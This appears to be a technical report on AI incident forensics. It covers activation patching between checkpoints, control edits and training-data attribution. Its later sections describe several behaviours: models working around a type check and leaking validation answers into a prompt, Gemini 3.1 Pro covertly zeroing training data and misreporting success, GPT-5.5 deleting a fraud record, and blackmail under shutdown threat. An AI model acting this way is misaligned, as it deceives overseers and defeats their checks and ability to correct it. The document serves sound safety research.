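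| Fresh rewording | 5% | 5% |
| Incident wording | 5% | 8.2% |

The two checkpoints are equally safe on average, and the rewording means the same as the original. Yet reverting to the earlier checkpoint and rewording the prompt each seem to prevent 39% of the harm. The interaction is 8.2 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 3.2 points, which looks like harm that requires both the prompt and the update.

If the same wordings are risky on both checkpoints, the incident wording averages 8.2% on the earlier one too, and the prompt appears to have caused the harm. More generally, if the wordings' rates on the two checkpoints have correlation $r$, the earlier checkpoint's expected rate on the incident wording is $5 + 3.2r$ percent. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a prompt layout works on one model correlates only weakly with how well it works on another, which suggests that $r$ can be well below 1. The investigator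 would have to measure $r$ for two checkpoints from the same model line.

*PatchBench* contains an example of this selection effect. The benchmark has 50 harmful requests for each of eight open models, and includes a request only if the model answered it. Four of the models were later tested without any patch on each request and 19 rewordings of it, and they refused 18% to 40% of these prompts. Assuming they still answered all the originals, they refused 19% to 42% of the rewordings. Rewording alone would therefore have seemed to fix up to about two fifths of the failures, even though the intent stayed the same.

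Researchers who design test scenarios face a similar problem. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no bad behaviour and had to adjust their scenarios to get some. They warn against threatening a model with shutdown, rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves, and then removing the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall, but it might have fallen after any change, because the scenario was tuned with the threat in place. They add that the researchers who ran the blackmail experiments listed adjustments of this kind. Deleting some other sentence might therefore have produced part of the fall from 86% to 18%.

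To limit the bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on random combinations of conditions and on randomly chosen models. Incident investigators need the same precaution if they have lost the exact prompt and must reconstruct it. They should judge a reconstruction by its harm rate averaged over both checkpoints and over versions with and without the suspected cause. Otherwise, they will tend to choose a reconstruction that supports their first suspicion.

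### Comparing families of wordings

An investigator can avoid most of these errors by testing many wordings. For the abusive chatbot, one family of prompts might express the tone instruction in 20 ways, such as "Match the tone of the post" and "Reply in the same tone as the post". A second family would pair each of these with a prompt that asks for the same length instead, keeping the rest of the phrasing and layout the same. The investigator should run every prompt through both checkpoints and replace the four single-prompt harm rates with each family's average at each checkpoint. These averages should exclude the original incident wording, because the investigator has it only because it produced a harmful output.

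*Control edits* keep the suspected instruction and change something that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, a date or the punctuation. They show how much the harm rate falls after any change to the wording that failed. Suppose the incident prompt has a harm rate of 8.2%, the control edits average 5%, and removing the tone instruction lowers the rate to 2%. The removal appears to prevent 6.2 percentage points of harm, but an irrelevant edit lowers the rate by 3.2 points on average, which leaves 3 for the instruction.

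The spread between control edits is also a better benchmark than sampling error alone. If the suspected edit reduces harm by 12 points and the control edits change it by anything from −15 to +10, the result is unremarkable, no matter how many replies were sampled. With 19 control edits, an investigator can check whether the suspected edit reduces harm more than all of them. If it were no different from the controls, this would happen only 5% of the time.

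Activation patching can use the same control. The investigator copies states from a reworded incident prompt that keeps the tone instruction and preferably has the same number of tokens. If these states lower the harm margin as much as those from the benign prompt, the benign-prompt patch has shown only that the run depends on the exact wording.

Running the control edits on both checkpoints helps to recognise cases like that in the Piggyback study by Zhao and colleagues. If trivial edits remove the harm on the incident checkpoint, and the earlier checkpoint is harmless with every wording, the update caused the harm and the prompt's exact wording only triggers it. If some rewordings make the earlier checkpoint produce harmful output, the update may only have changed which wordings are risky.

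To guard against lucky edits, the investigator can split the wordings into two groups at the start, using one to find a promising edit or patching site and the other to test it. In the example with five edits, the investigator would then try the winning edit's replacement text in new phrasings, and their average rate would return to about 5%.

The test group should include prompts that resemble the training data, since a random sample could miss a trigger like the Python format. Li and colleagues found that the closer a prompt's activations in the original model were to those of the fine-tuning examples, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour that developers had tried to suppress during fine-tuning.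 It also reports that similarity in activations predicts the triggers better than similarity of text.

When there are several suspects, an investigator can vary them all at once. Järviniemi and colleagues set each of 12 conditions independently and at random, then fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_{M,E} + \sum_{i=1}^{12} c_i(F_i)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of bad behaviour, $F_i$ is the value of condition $i$, $c_i$ is its effect, and $b_{M,E}$ is a baseline for each model and scenario. For an incident, the conditions could be the suspected instruction, the layout and the filler, and extra terms could let each effect differ between checkpoints. Assigning the conditions at random keeps the suspected instruction from always appearing with the same layout.

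An average over a family of 20 phrasings describes the tone instruction in general, but it can hide an effect specific to the exact prompt in the incident. If training had made that string a hidden trigger for the harm, the average would dilute the effect almost to nothing. The investigator should therefore report the exact prompt's rates on both checkpoints, to show whether a rollback would have prevented this incident, alongside the family averages, to show whether removing the instruction would prevent similar ones.

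### A neighbourhood of 30 prompts

*PatchBench* offers a ready design for the prompt side. A language model generates 29 variations of each harmful request:

| Prompts | Number | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 1 | Refusal |
| Paraphrases | 10 | Refusal |
| Translations into French and Spanish | 2 | Refusal |
| Changes of punctuation | 3 | Refusal |
| Inverted capital letters | 1 | Refusal |
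| Spelling or grammar variants | 3 | Refusal |
| Benign requests with the same structure | 5 | An answer |
| Benign requests that reuse the main harmful words | 5 | An answer |

The researchers checked about 50 of these neighbourhoods by hand and got stable results when they repeated the analysis with a different generating model. They detected refusals with an automatic classifier, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies.

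They evaluated four methods that add a direction associated with refusal to the model's activations. The patches in an incident investigation instead copy activations from another run. AST adds the direction to every prompt. CAST adds it only when the activations match certain patterns, AdaSteer adjusts its strength according to a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer learns limits intended to protect ordinary use. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of the 10 benign prompts that it did not refuse.

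| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

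In the row without any method, Qwen refused 40.1% of the time. AST raised that to 95.6%, a gain of 55.5 points. If the test had included only requests that Qwen had already answered, it would have lacked this baseline, and the same final rate would have looked like a gain of about 95 points.

The benign prompts measure how much each method over-refuses. CAST lowered Llama's score on them by 26.3 points, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points. In Llama, AlphaSteer seldom blocked benign requests for containing harmful words but often blocked those with the same structure as the harmful request, so it seems to have responded partly to format.

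An incident investigator would need to change this design in three ways. *PatchBench* counts refusals, but an abusive chatbot can stop being abusive without refusing, so the investigator should grade harm directly. Its benign prompts, which test for side effects, vary the topic freely, but testing the tone instruction requires benign prompts that differ from the harmful ones only in that instruction. *PatchBench* also examines each model by itself, so the investigator should also run every prompt through the earlier checkpoint, with and without the patch.

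## When the patch itself creates the effect

Even with well-chosen prompts, a patch can produce misleading results. A patched run combines a state from one run with states from another, and the model may never produce that combination in ordinary use. The unusual combination may then change the output in ways that have little to do with the cause of the harm.

### States that no prompt would produce

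Suppose an investigator copies the layer-16 state at "tone" from the incident prompt into the run with "length". The copied state encodes an instruction about tone, but the states at the words after it still come from a prompt about length. This mismatch doesn't occur in ordinary runs, and training did not include it, so the later layers' response to it is partly arbitrary.

Swaps between checkpoints add another mismatch, because the layers that receive the copied state were trained with different layers below them. Laubrock found clear signs of this in Apertus, whose score for telling AI-written summaries from human ones fell from 0.43 to −0.04 with fine-tuning, a drop of 0.47. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the words after the summary into the base model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, a drop of 0.91. One site can't carry nearly twice the whole difference between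 the checkpoints, so combining the two models must have caused some of the drop. A hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, higher than either original, although fine-tuning had lowered the score.

Laubrock tested whether mixing layers disturbs any judgment by repeating the layer swaps on true and false statements about assorted facts, where fine-tuning had changed little. None of 14 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two originals, compared with 6 of 18 on the summaries. For OLMo 2, the counts were 1 of 14 on the facts and 4 of 18 on the summaries. This is only partly reassuring, because both models judged the facts well above chance but the summaries close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that a fair control would be another near-chance judgment that fine-tuning had not changed, but did not run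 one.

The same problem arises when a harm margin is close to zero, because almost any small change to the activations can change which token the model ranks higher. A harmless pair of tokens with a similarly small margin would be a better control than a pair with a large margin.

A low total probability on the two scored tokens is a warning sign that takes little compute to check. The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50, with its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model, put only 39% of its probability on the two possible answers, while the original models put 68% and 83% on them. No such sign appeared in the hybrid's text. All the Apertus hybrids wrote fluently, and their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 6.0 and 6.7.

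### Broken replies that look like a removed cause

In a reliance test, the harm can disappear because the model has stopped writing sensible text. Loos and Eberle found this when fine-tuned models had to parse sentences into labelled trees using the original model's keys and values for both prompt and reply. The replies ended in loops of repeated labels or brackets 17% of the time in Qwen2.5, 34% in Llama and 41% in Qwen3.5. Each loop counts as a failure to parse, so the drop in correct parses overstates how much the skill depends on information in the cache.

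Software detected the loops by checking for repeated strings at the end of a reply and for too few distinct words or character sequences. Loops were rare in the other tasks. A language model also graded coherence for the conventions and sycophancy, and average scores were 97 to 99 out of 100. The models fine-tuned to answer in German were slightly less coherent even without a patch. Patched replies should therefore be compared with replies from both unpatched models, since even those may not get a perfect score.

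Filtering out incoherent replies can distort a harm rate too. Loos and Eberle exclude them when they calculate rates of misalignment, which is reasonable if few replies are incoherent. But suppose 5 of 100 replies are harmful, and a patch turns 50 of the harmless ones into nonsense. The harm rate among coherent replies doubles from 5% to 10%, although the patch has produced no new harmful replies. Also reporting the harm rate among all 100 replies would show that it stayed at 5%.

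The score they use to track the effect of the cache token by token has a similar weakness, because it depends only on the ratio of the patched model's distances from the two checkpoints. It is 0.5 if both distances are 0.1 and also if both are 5, even though in the second case the patched model resembles neither checkpoint. An investigator should therefore report the two distances along with the score.

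### Compensation and patches across several layers

A patch can also seem to have less effect than it does because the model recovers the missing information from somewhere else. The backup attention heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe do this inside the network. If the model writes out its reasoning, it can also get an intermediate result from its own earlier text.

Dalton tested this with worked solutions to addition problems. When a model was about to use a carried 1, blocking its attention to the words that applied the carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random passage. But the passage just before often stated the same carry, and blocking both disrupted the final checkpoint's answers significantly more than blocking two random passages. Some of that disruption may have come from something other than losing the carry, since blocking both passages also changed other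 digits and kept some replies from finishing.

If an investigator patches only the prompt but scores the whole logged reply, the model can still use the harmful words early in the reply to predict the later ones. This can make the patch's effect look smaller than it is.

Patching several layers at once can have the opposite result by preventing later components from compensating. Suppose component A adds 2 logits to the harm margin under the incident prompt and nothing under the benign one. Under the benign prompt, a later component B cancels half of anything A adds, but B is inactive under the incident prompt.

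| Copied from the incident run into the benign run | Change in harm margin |
|---|---|
| Output of A | +1 |
| Output of B | 0 |
| Outputs of A and B | +2 |

Copying B's output alone has no effect because that output is zero in both runs. Copying it together with A's output disables B, the safeguard, so the joint effect is 2 logits, twice the sum of the separate effects. An investigator who attributed the whole increase to a harmful signal from A would miss that half of it depends on disabling B.

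This is one possible reason why Zhang and Nanda's windows of neighbouring layers had larger effects than the sum of their single-layer effects. Neither measurement is always better, because a single-layer patch can understate a signal the model replaces from elsewhere, and a wide patch can override a response the model would normally make. A KV-cache swap replaces keys and values in every layer, so its effect can't be attributed to any one layer.

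### Directions that open an unused route

Copying only part of a state can mislead, even though it seems safer than copying all of it. If later layers respond to a direction that never varies in ordinary runs, a patch can push the state along that direction and produce a strong effect through a pathway the model wasn't using. In *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) call a misleading result of patching a subspace an "interpretability illusion", and Zhou cites the paper for the risk of opening such dormant pathways.

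A small example shows how this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream. The incident prompt's state has 2 units of $a$ and the benign prompt's has none, but later layers ignore $a$. Both states have zero units of $b$, though each unit of $b$ would add 8 logits to the harm margin. The investigator copies the part of the difference that lies along

$$v = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

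The difference between the two states is $2a$, so the patch adds

$$(v \cdot 2a)\,v = \sqrt{2}\,v = a + b$$

The benign run now contains one unit of $b$, and its harm margin rises by 8, even though the incident run never contained any $b$. Copying the whole state would add $2a$ and leave the margin unchanged. When a partial patch changes the margin but the full patch does not, there is strong reason to suspect that the patch itself created the effect.

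A patch along $v$ can mislead even when the full patch also raises the margin. Suppose the incident state also has one unit of a third direction, $c$, which adds 8 logits to the margin. The full patch then raises the margin by 8, as does the patch along $v$. Copying everything except the part along $v$ adds $a - b + c$, which changes the margin by $-8 + 8 = 0$. The direction $v$ seems to explain the entire effect and the rest of the state none of it, although the real cause is $c$.

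This pattern resembles the tool-choice result of Yu and colleagues, where one direction changed most choices and the rest of the state changed few. But they estimated their direction from the difference between two kinds of natural state, which leaves less room for components that never vary. The risk is greater when software searches for the direction with the largest effect, because it can select a dormant route as easily as one the model normally uses. An investigator can check which parts of the chosen direction later layers respond to, and whether those parts differ between the two unpatched runs. A part that is constant across these two prompts may still affect the model's output on others, so the check applies only to this incident.

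Testing on new prompts also catches searches that fit quirks of their examples. Dalton used distributed alignment search to learn which part of a state to swap to change a carry. The search trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and chose about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions. On 64 new pairs, the swap gave exactly the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time for the earlier checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one.

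### What each control rules out

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Put a run's own state back | Errors in saving or replacing states | Any effect of a foreign state |
| Copy the other checkpoint's state for the target's own prompt | An effect that comes only from crossing checkpoints | A mismatch specific to the test state |
| Make a random change of matched size | An effect that any disturbance this large would have | Whether the copied information is the suspected cause |
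| Copy a state from an unrelated prompt | An effect that any natural state from elsewhere would have | Other differences between the incident and benign prompts |
| Check coherence | Nonsense counted as recovery or harm | Fluent replies from a distorted state |
| Patch in both directions | A verdict that rests on damage in one direction | Causes that work only together, or that can replace each other |

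Zhou patched a model's own state back into it and recovered the original logits exactly. A small difference in this test may come from the hardware rather than a coding error. Laubrock found that the log-odds for the same text differed by up to 0.10 between two types of GPU, and therefore compared the patched runs in each layer sweep only with unpatched runs from the same sweep.

The same-input control applies when a patch changes both the prompt and the checkpoint. Suppose the incident checkpoint has a margin of −3 under the benign prompt, and patching in the earlier checkpoint's state from the incident prompt raises it to +2. This 5-logit increase could come from the prompt, the checkpoint, or both. The control patches in the earlier checkpoint's state from the benign prompt instead. If that raises the margin to 0, then 3 of the 5 logits come from changing checkpoints and only 2 from changing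 the prompt.

Dalton subtracted this control in the experiment that crossed two checkpoints on addition problems. Before the main test, Dalton tried 93 combinations of 31 layer boundaries and three text lengths on 16 problems. The combination chosen for the main test failed on 64 new problems, moving the margin for the predicted digit by only −0.006 in one checkpoint and −0.016 in the other. This failure shows the risk of searching many sites and reporting the best.

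The small positive effects on naturally written pairs are weak evidence, partly because only 15 of the 128 pairs had solutions that could be lined up. The effects were also small. At layer 27, a typical effect on the single digit was 0.3, which multiplies the digit's odds by about 1.35. Effects on the complete answer at that layer were 0.02 to 0.10, and all four confidence intervals included zero. The control can remove the disturbance caused by patching between checkpoints, but it doesn't make effects this weak convincing.

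The control also can't help when the patch changes the checkpoint but not the prompt, because the same-input swap is then the experiment itself. The investigator can instead check whether the swap disturbs a harmless behaviour that training didn't change, and whether the two checkpoints' states correspond.

Zhou did this with a rotation check. On half of the prompts, Zhou fitted the rotation or reflection that best matches the states of two checkpoints:

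$$R^{*} = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\ \lVert X_1R - X_2\rVert_F$$

Each row of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a state from one checkpoint, minus that checkpoint's average. The vertical bars measure the total mismatch, and the condition on $R$ allows only rotations and reflections. On the other half of the prompts, the average interaction between early and late layers was 1.609 logits without the correction and 1.615 with it, so a general rotation of the states doesn't explain Zhou's result. The check doesn't rule out other mismatches, such as a feature that only one checkpoint has or a feature that changes form from prompt to prompt.

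A common measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can't replace this check. Laubrock reports CKA values of 0.97 to 0.999 between base and fine-tuned models at the words of the summaries, where 1 means the two sets of states have the same arrangement. But CKA ignores rotations, so two models would also score 1 if their states were rotated relative to each other, and a vector copied between them would point the wrong way. The values were lower, between 0.44 and 0.99, at the position where the answer forms, and these are the more relevant values for patches at that position.

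### Choosing a random change

A random patch needs to match the size of the tested change, and the simplest way to do this is to add a random vector of the same length. In one steering experiment, Dalton compared a direction that encodes the carry with three perpendicular random directions, moving the state equally far along each. The carry direction had almost no more effect than the random ones on either checkpoint.

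Comparing steps of equal length can still be unfair, because a model's states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step that is ordinary in one direction may be extreme in another. Laubrock therefore used two kinds of control, one with steps of equal length and one with steps of two standard deviations along each direction. The random directions came from the 20 directions in which states varied most, or from differences between random halves of the texts. Laubrock also reported how often a shifted state stayed between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the unshifted ones. An incident investigator could add the same check to any patch along a direction, although a state can be within the normal range along that direction and still be an unusual combination of values overall.

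Random changes can have large effects. Zhou tested signed permutations, which rearrange a vector's numbers and flip some of their signs without changing its length, and their effect was 31% as large as the real patch's. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, noise made a model much less likely to resist an attack. An investigator should therefore rank the real patch against many random ones, because it may have a larger effect than a single random one by chance.

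A state from an unrelated prompt is often a tougher control because it has the structure of a real state. Yu and colleagues used random states from the same layer as controls in their agent runs. For the chatbot, the investigator could patch in states from prompts about recipes or train times, taken at the same template position, and check that they don't also produce or remove the abuse.

### When the two directions disagree

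Patching in both directions helps to tell whether a patch transferred a behaviour or damaged one, because damage can easily stop a behaviour but seldom creates one. In the parsing task, giving the fine-tuned models the original cache stopped many correct parses, but giving the original models the fine-tuned cache did not enable them to parse. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the cache held the skill.

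Gemma 3 4B gave an even more lopsided result in Laubrock's test of negated statements, where post-training had greatly improved the answers. Copying the base model's states at the statement into the post-trained model at layer 11 removed nearly all of the improvement, cutting the score from 3.42 to 0.09. Copying the post-trained model's states into the base model recovered at most 19% of the improvement at any layer. The improvement may depend on both the post-trained model's states at the statement and its later layers, or the base model's states may disrupt the post-trained model. Copying states from unrelated statements into the post-trained model would help to distinguish these explanations. The base model's score is also harder to trust because the model gave the two possible answers only about a fifth of its probability.

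### When no single site has an effect

Patching thousands of sites one at a time can show no effect even when the harmful output has an internal cause. Suppose three sites carry the same harmful signal, and the model turns abusive if at least two of them carry it. Replacing any one in the harmful run leaves two, so the abuse continues. Copying any one into the harmless run gives only one, so no abuse appears. Replacing any two together in the harmful run would stop the abuse, but finding such combinations by brute force quickly takes a lot of compute, because 1,000 sites form 499,500 pairs.

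If two prompts of equal length produce different outputs on one checkpoint, the model's internal states must differ, because swapping the states at every position would also swap the outputs. A series of null results therefore means that the patches did not capture how the difference travels through those states. Between checkpoints, the changed weights may also lie after the patched layer, so even swapping the states at every position in that layer may have no effect.

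The layers tested matter as much as the number of sites. When Laubrock copied the base model's states for the words of a summary into the fine-tuned Apertus model, the swap recovered 30% to 64% of the sensitivity lost in fine-tuning at layers 4 to 12. It had no effect from layer 14 onwards, because by the middle layers the positions after the summary had already used the fine-tuned model's own states for those words.

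A site can matter at only some layers, as in Gemma 3 12B. At layer 16 of 48, patching the states at the words before a negated statement transferred 90% of the improvement from post-training, and patching those after it transferred 9%. By layer 20, the states before the statement transferred only 30% and those after it 100%. An investigator who skipped the lower third of the network would have missed most of the earlier words' contribution. Here too, the base model seldom favoured either of the two answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

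A patch can also show no effect because the measure has reached its limit. After fine-tuning, Apertus ranked every pair of negated statements correctly, so a patch that weakened its preferences without reversing any would have left its score unchanged. A harm rate of 100% has the same problem, so the harm margin is the better measure there.

Before trusting a null result, an investigator should check that the setup can detect a known effect. Dalton tested this by giving the earlier and final checkpoints written solutions that ended in wrong answers. The solutions came from the earlier checkpoint and covered ten problems that both checkpoints could solve unaided. The earlier checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint seven times. The written reasoning clearly influenced both, so an unresponsive setup could not explain why Dalton found no reliable difference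 in how the two checkpoints used it.

A precise null result is still useful if the claim is narrow. In the earlier checkpoint, Dalton's steering along the carry direction changed the log-odds of the predicted answer by 0.004 more than random steering did, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.012. That rules out any sizeable average effect of this direction at the tokens and layers tested. The model may still use carry information that is spread over several tokens or layers, or that a single direction can't capture.

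If no single-site patch stops the abuse, the investigator can replace a large block of positions at one layer, then divide it into smaller blocks and patch each separately. If replacing the whole block stops the abuse but replacing either half alone does not, each half can probably produce the abuse without the other. If replacing either half alone stops it, the abuse probably needs both. Each block needs its own random and unrelated-state controls, because replacing more positions disturbs the model more.

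## What a located cause leaves unexplained

Suppose the patches in the chatbot example pass every control, and the developer learns that the update changed how the later layers use the instruction "Match the tone of the post". The developer still doesn't know whether the model abused people knowingly or by mistake, which training examples produced the change, or whether a repair that works on the tested prompts will work on new ones. Patching can help answer each of these questions, but patching alone cannot settle any of them.

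### Misalignment or mistake

The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the AI system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Model forensics is the post's term for finding out which one happened.

The right repair depends on why the model acted as it did. Suppose a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If it was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

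The post mainly argues that behaviour alone can't establish motive, because many motives can lead to the same action and some of them would not occur to a human investigator. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 fabricating search results after testers had planted false, defamatory material about the company in the real ones. Closer inspection showed that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, although the fabrication had looked like deception.

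A state located by patching is ambiguous in the same way. If copying it into a harmless run produces abuse, the state might represent that the user wants abuse, that nobody will mind, or that the developer would object but the post deserves it. Any of these would raise the harm margin.

The post also considers a model in which one circuit drives an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Reading the second circuit would suggest that the model knew the action was bad, but replacing that circuit's state would not change the action. Whether such a model acts knowingly depends partly on how "knowingly" is defined. The post largely avoids this problem by defining motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts.

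### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The paper behind the post, *Model Incrimination* (2026), covers six simulated environments in which models behave badly. The researchers looked for possible motives in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, then tested those motives by changing the environment. Since nobody knows the true motive, they judged each explanation by whether independent experiments agreed.

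In one environment, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs, and it often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

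The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort. Workarounds became steadily rarer as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as effort avoidance would predict. But the same trend would fit a model that misinterpreted its task as excluding a large clean-up. Such a model should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when someone describes the situation in the third person, and Kimi never did.

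They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss a workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after an honest fix, but Kimi didn't.

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew the user didn't want. The workaround rate also limits the test, because Kimi has something to hide in only about 13 of every 100 runs.

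Patching a state from a run with few errors into a run with many might stop the workaround. That would show where in the model the amount of work affects the decision, but not whether Kimi had also registered that the user would object.

In another task, Kimi wrote answers from a validation set directly into a prompt it was supposed to improve. It stopped when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post treats this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. This interpretation is less convincing, because a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

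Active concealment is stronger evidence that a model knew what it was doing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment and secretly replaced its key data with zeros. It reported that the run had succeeded and admitted the change only when asked directly. In its reasoning, it had noted that cancelling the run would alert the team. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. It remarked in 12 of the 20 that it might be in an evaluation, though covert interference was only slightly more common in those runs.

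Their fraud scenario is harder to classify. GPT-5.5 deleted the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment at the request of a fictional company founder, without mentioning fraud. In another run, it recognised that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. GPT-5.5 could therefore recognise the problem, but this doesn't show that it had done so when it deleted the record.

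### Reading activations without changing them

If a tool could read a model's reasons from its activations, an investigator might need fewer experiments. In August 2026, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues) tested three such tools using CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviours in ordinary transcripts and investigates them by editing prompts.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, each time editing the prompt, sampling again and measuring how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them. They used only the measured effects of the edits to evaluate the tools.

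For the evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also query the target model's activations up to five times, using one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words
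- a sparse autoencoder

None of the three led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The tools sometimes helped. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameter names were misleading. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which suggested that the names were the cause. But in other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. It usually described the suspected feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

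CHIVE tested tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not check whether patching results help to predict the effects of prompt edits, so CHIVE's result is not evidence for or against patching. Patching measures whether changing a state changes the behaviour, which the tools' output left out.

Karvonen and colleagues also set out several limits on their negative result:

- Anyone who can sample from the model can find the answers in this test by running the edits. Developers normally use these tools on questions that sampling cannot settle.
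- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. A more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation.
- Developers often use the tools to ask what a model believed, not what an edit would do.
- Investigators can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

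Still, they argue that claims about belief often imply a prediction. The claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have tried it otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone checks them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

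### From a changed checkpoint to its training data

Patching between checkpoints can show where training changed a model, but not which examples changed it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced one harmful change in OLMo 2 7B to the training examples that caused it. The model's developer publishes the training data and the checkpoints between stages. They compared the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning with the one after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt and moves the model towards the accepted reply and away from the rejected one.

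After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 such requests with 100 replies each. The checkpoint from before DPO almost never complied, with or without the instruction. The DPO checkpoint rarely complied without the instruction but gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time with it. The harmful replies therefore depended on both the formatting instruction and the DPO training.

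To find the responsible examples, they represented the change in behaviour and each training pair as directions in the residual stream:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(p, r_1) - \bar{a}(p, r_0)$$

$$v_d = \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the earlier and later checkpoints' replies to prompt $p$, $r_d^{+}$ and $r_d^{-}$ are the accepted and rejected replies in training pair $d$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a reply's tokens. All activations come from running the earlier checkpoint on the replies, including the later checkpoint's, so the method doesn't require the two checkpoints' states to be interchangeable.

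Xiao and Aranguri averaged the first vector over 150 prompts at layer 20, then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely each pair's $v_d$ matched its direction. Adding the averaged vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but had very little effect on harmful requests without one. The vector thus captured something specific to the combination of a harmful request and a formatting instruction.

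A high rank shows only a correlation, so they repeated the DPO training from the earlier checkpoint after either removing the highest-ranked pairs or relabelling them by swapping the accepted and rejected replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies after each change, compared with 7.63% for the unedited data.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 relabelled | 30,000 relabelled |
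|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ranking | 5.13 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 1.66 |
| Gradient ranking | 3.75 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ranking by a language model | 3.48 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 3.73 |
| At random | 6.78 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 4.96 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations cut harmful replies by 63%, and relabelling them instead cut those replies by 78%. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than OpenAI had for the goblins, because OpenAI did not report retraining without the suspected reward. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. A language model had graded the replies and had apparently preferred compliance in these cases.

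Relabelling 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful replies, to 4.96%, so the reduction from relabelling doesn't depend entirely on which pairs are chosen. Relabelling also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, regardless of how Xiao and Aranguri chose the pairs. Removing pairs did not lower accuracy.

Small differences between the ranking methods may mean little. Removing random pairs, in three different amounts, gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the reported intervals of about ±0.5 percentage points would suggest. Those intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The drop to 2.86% is still far below the range from random removal.

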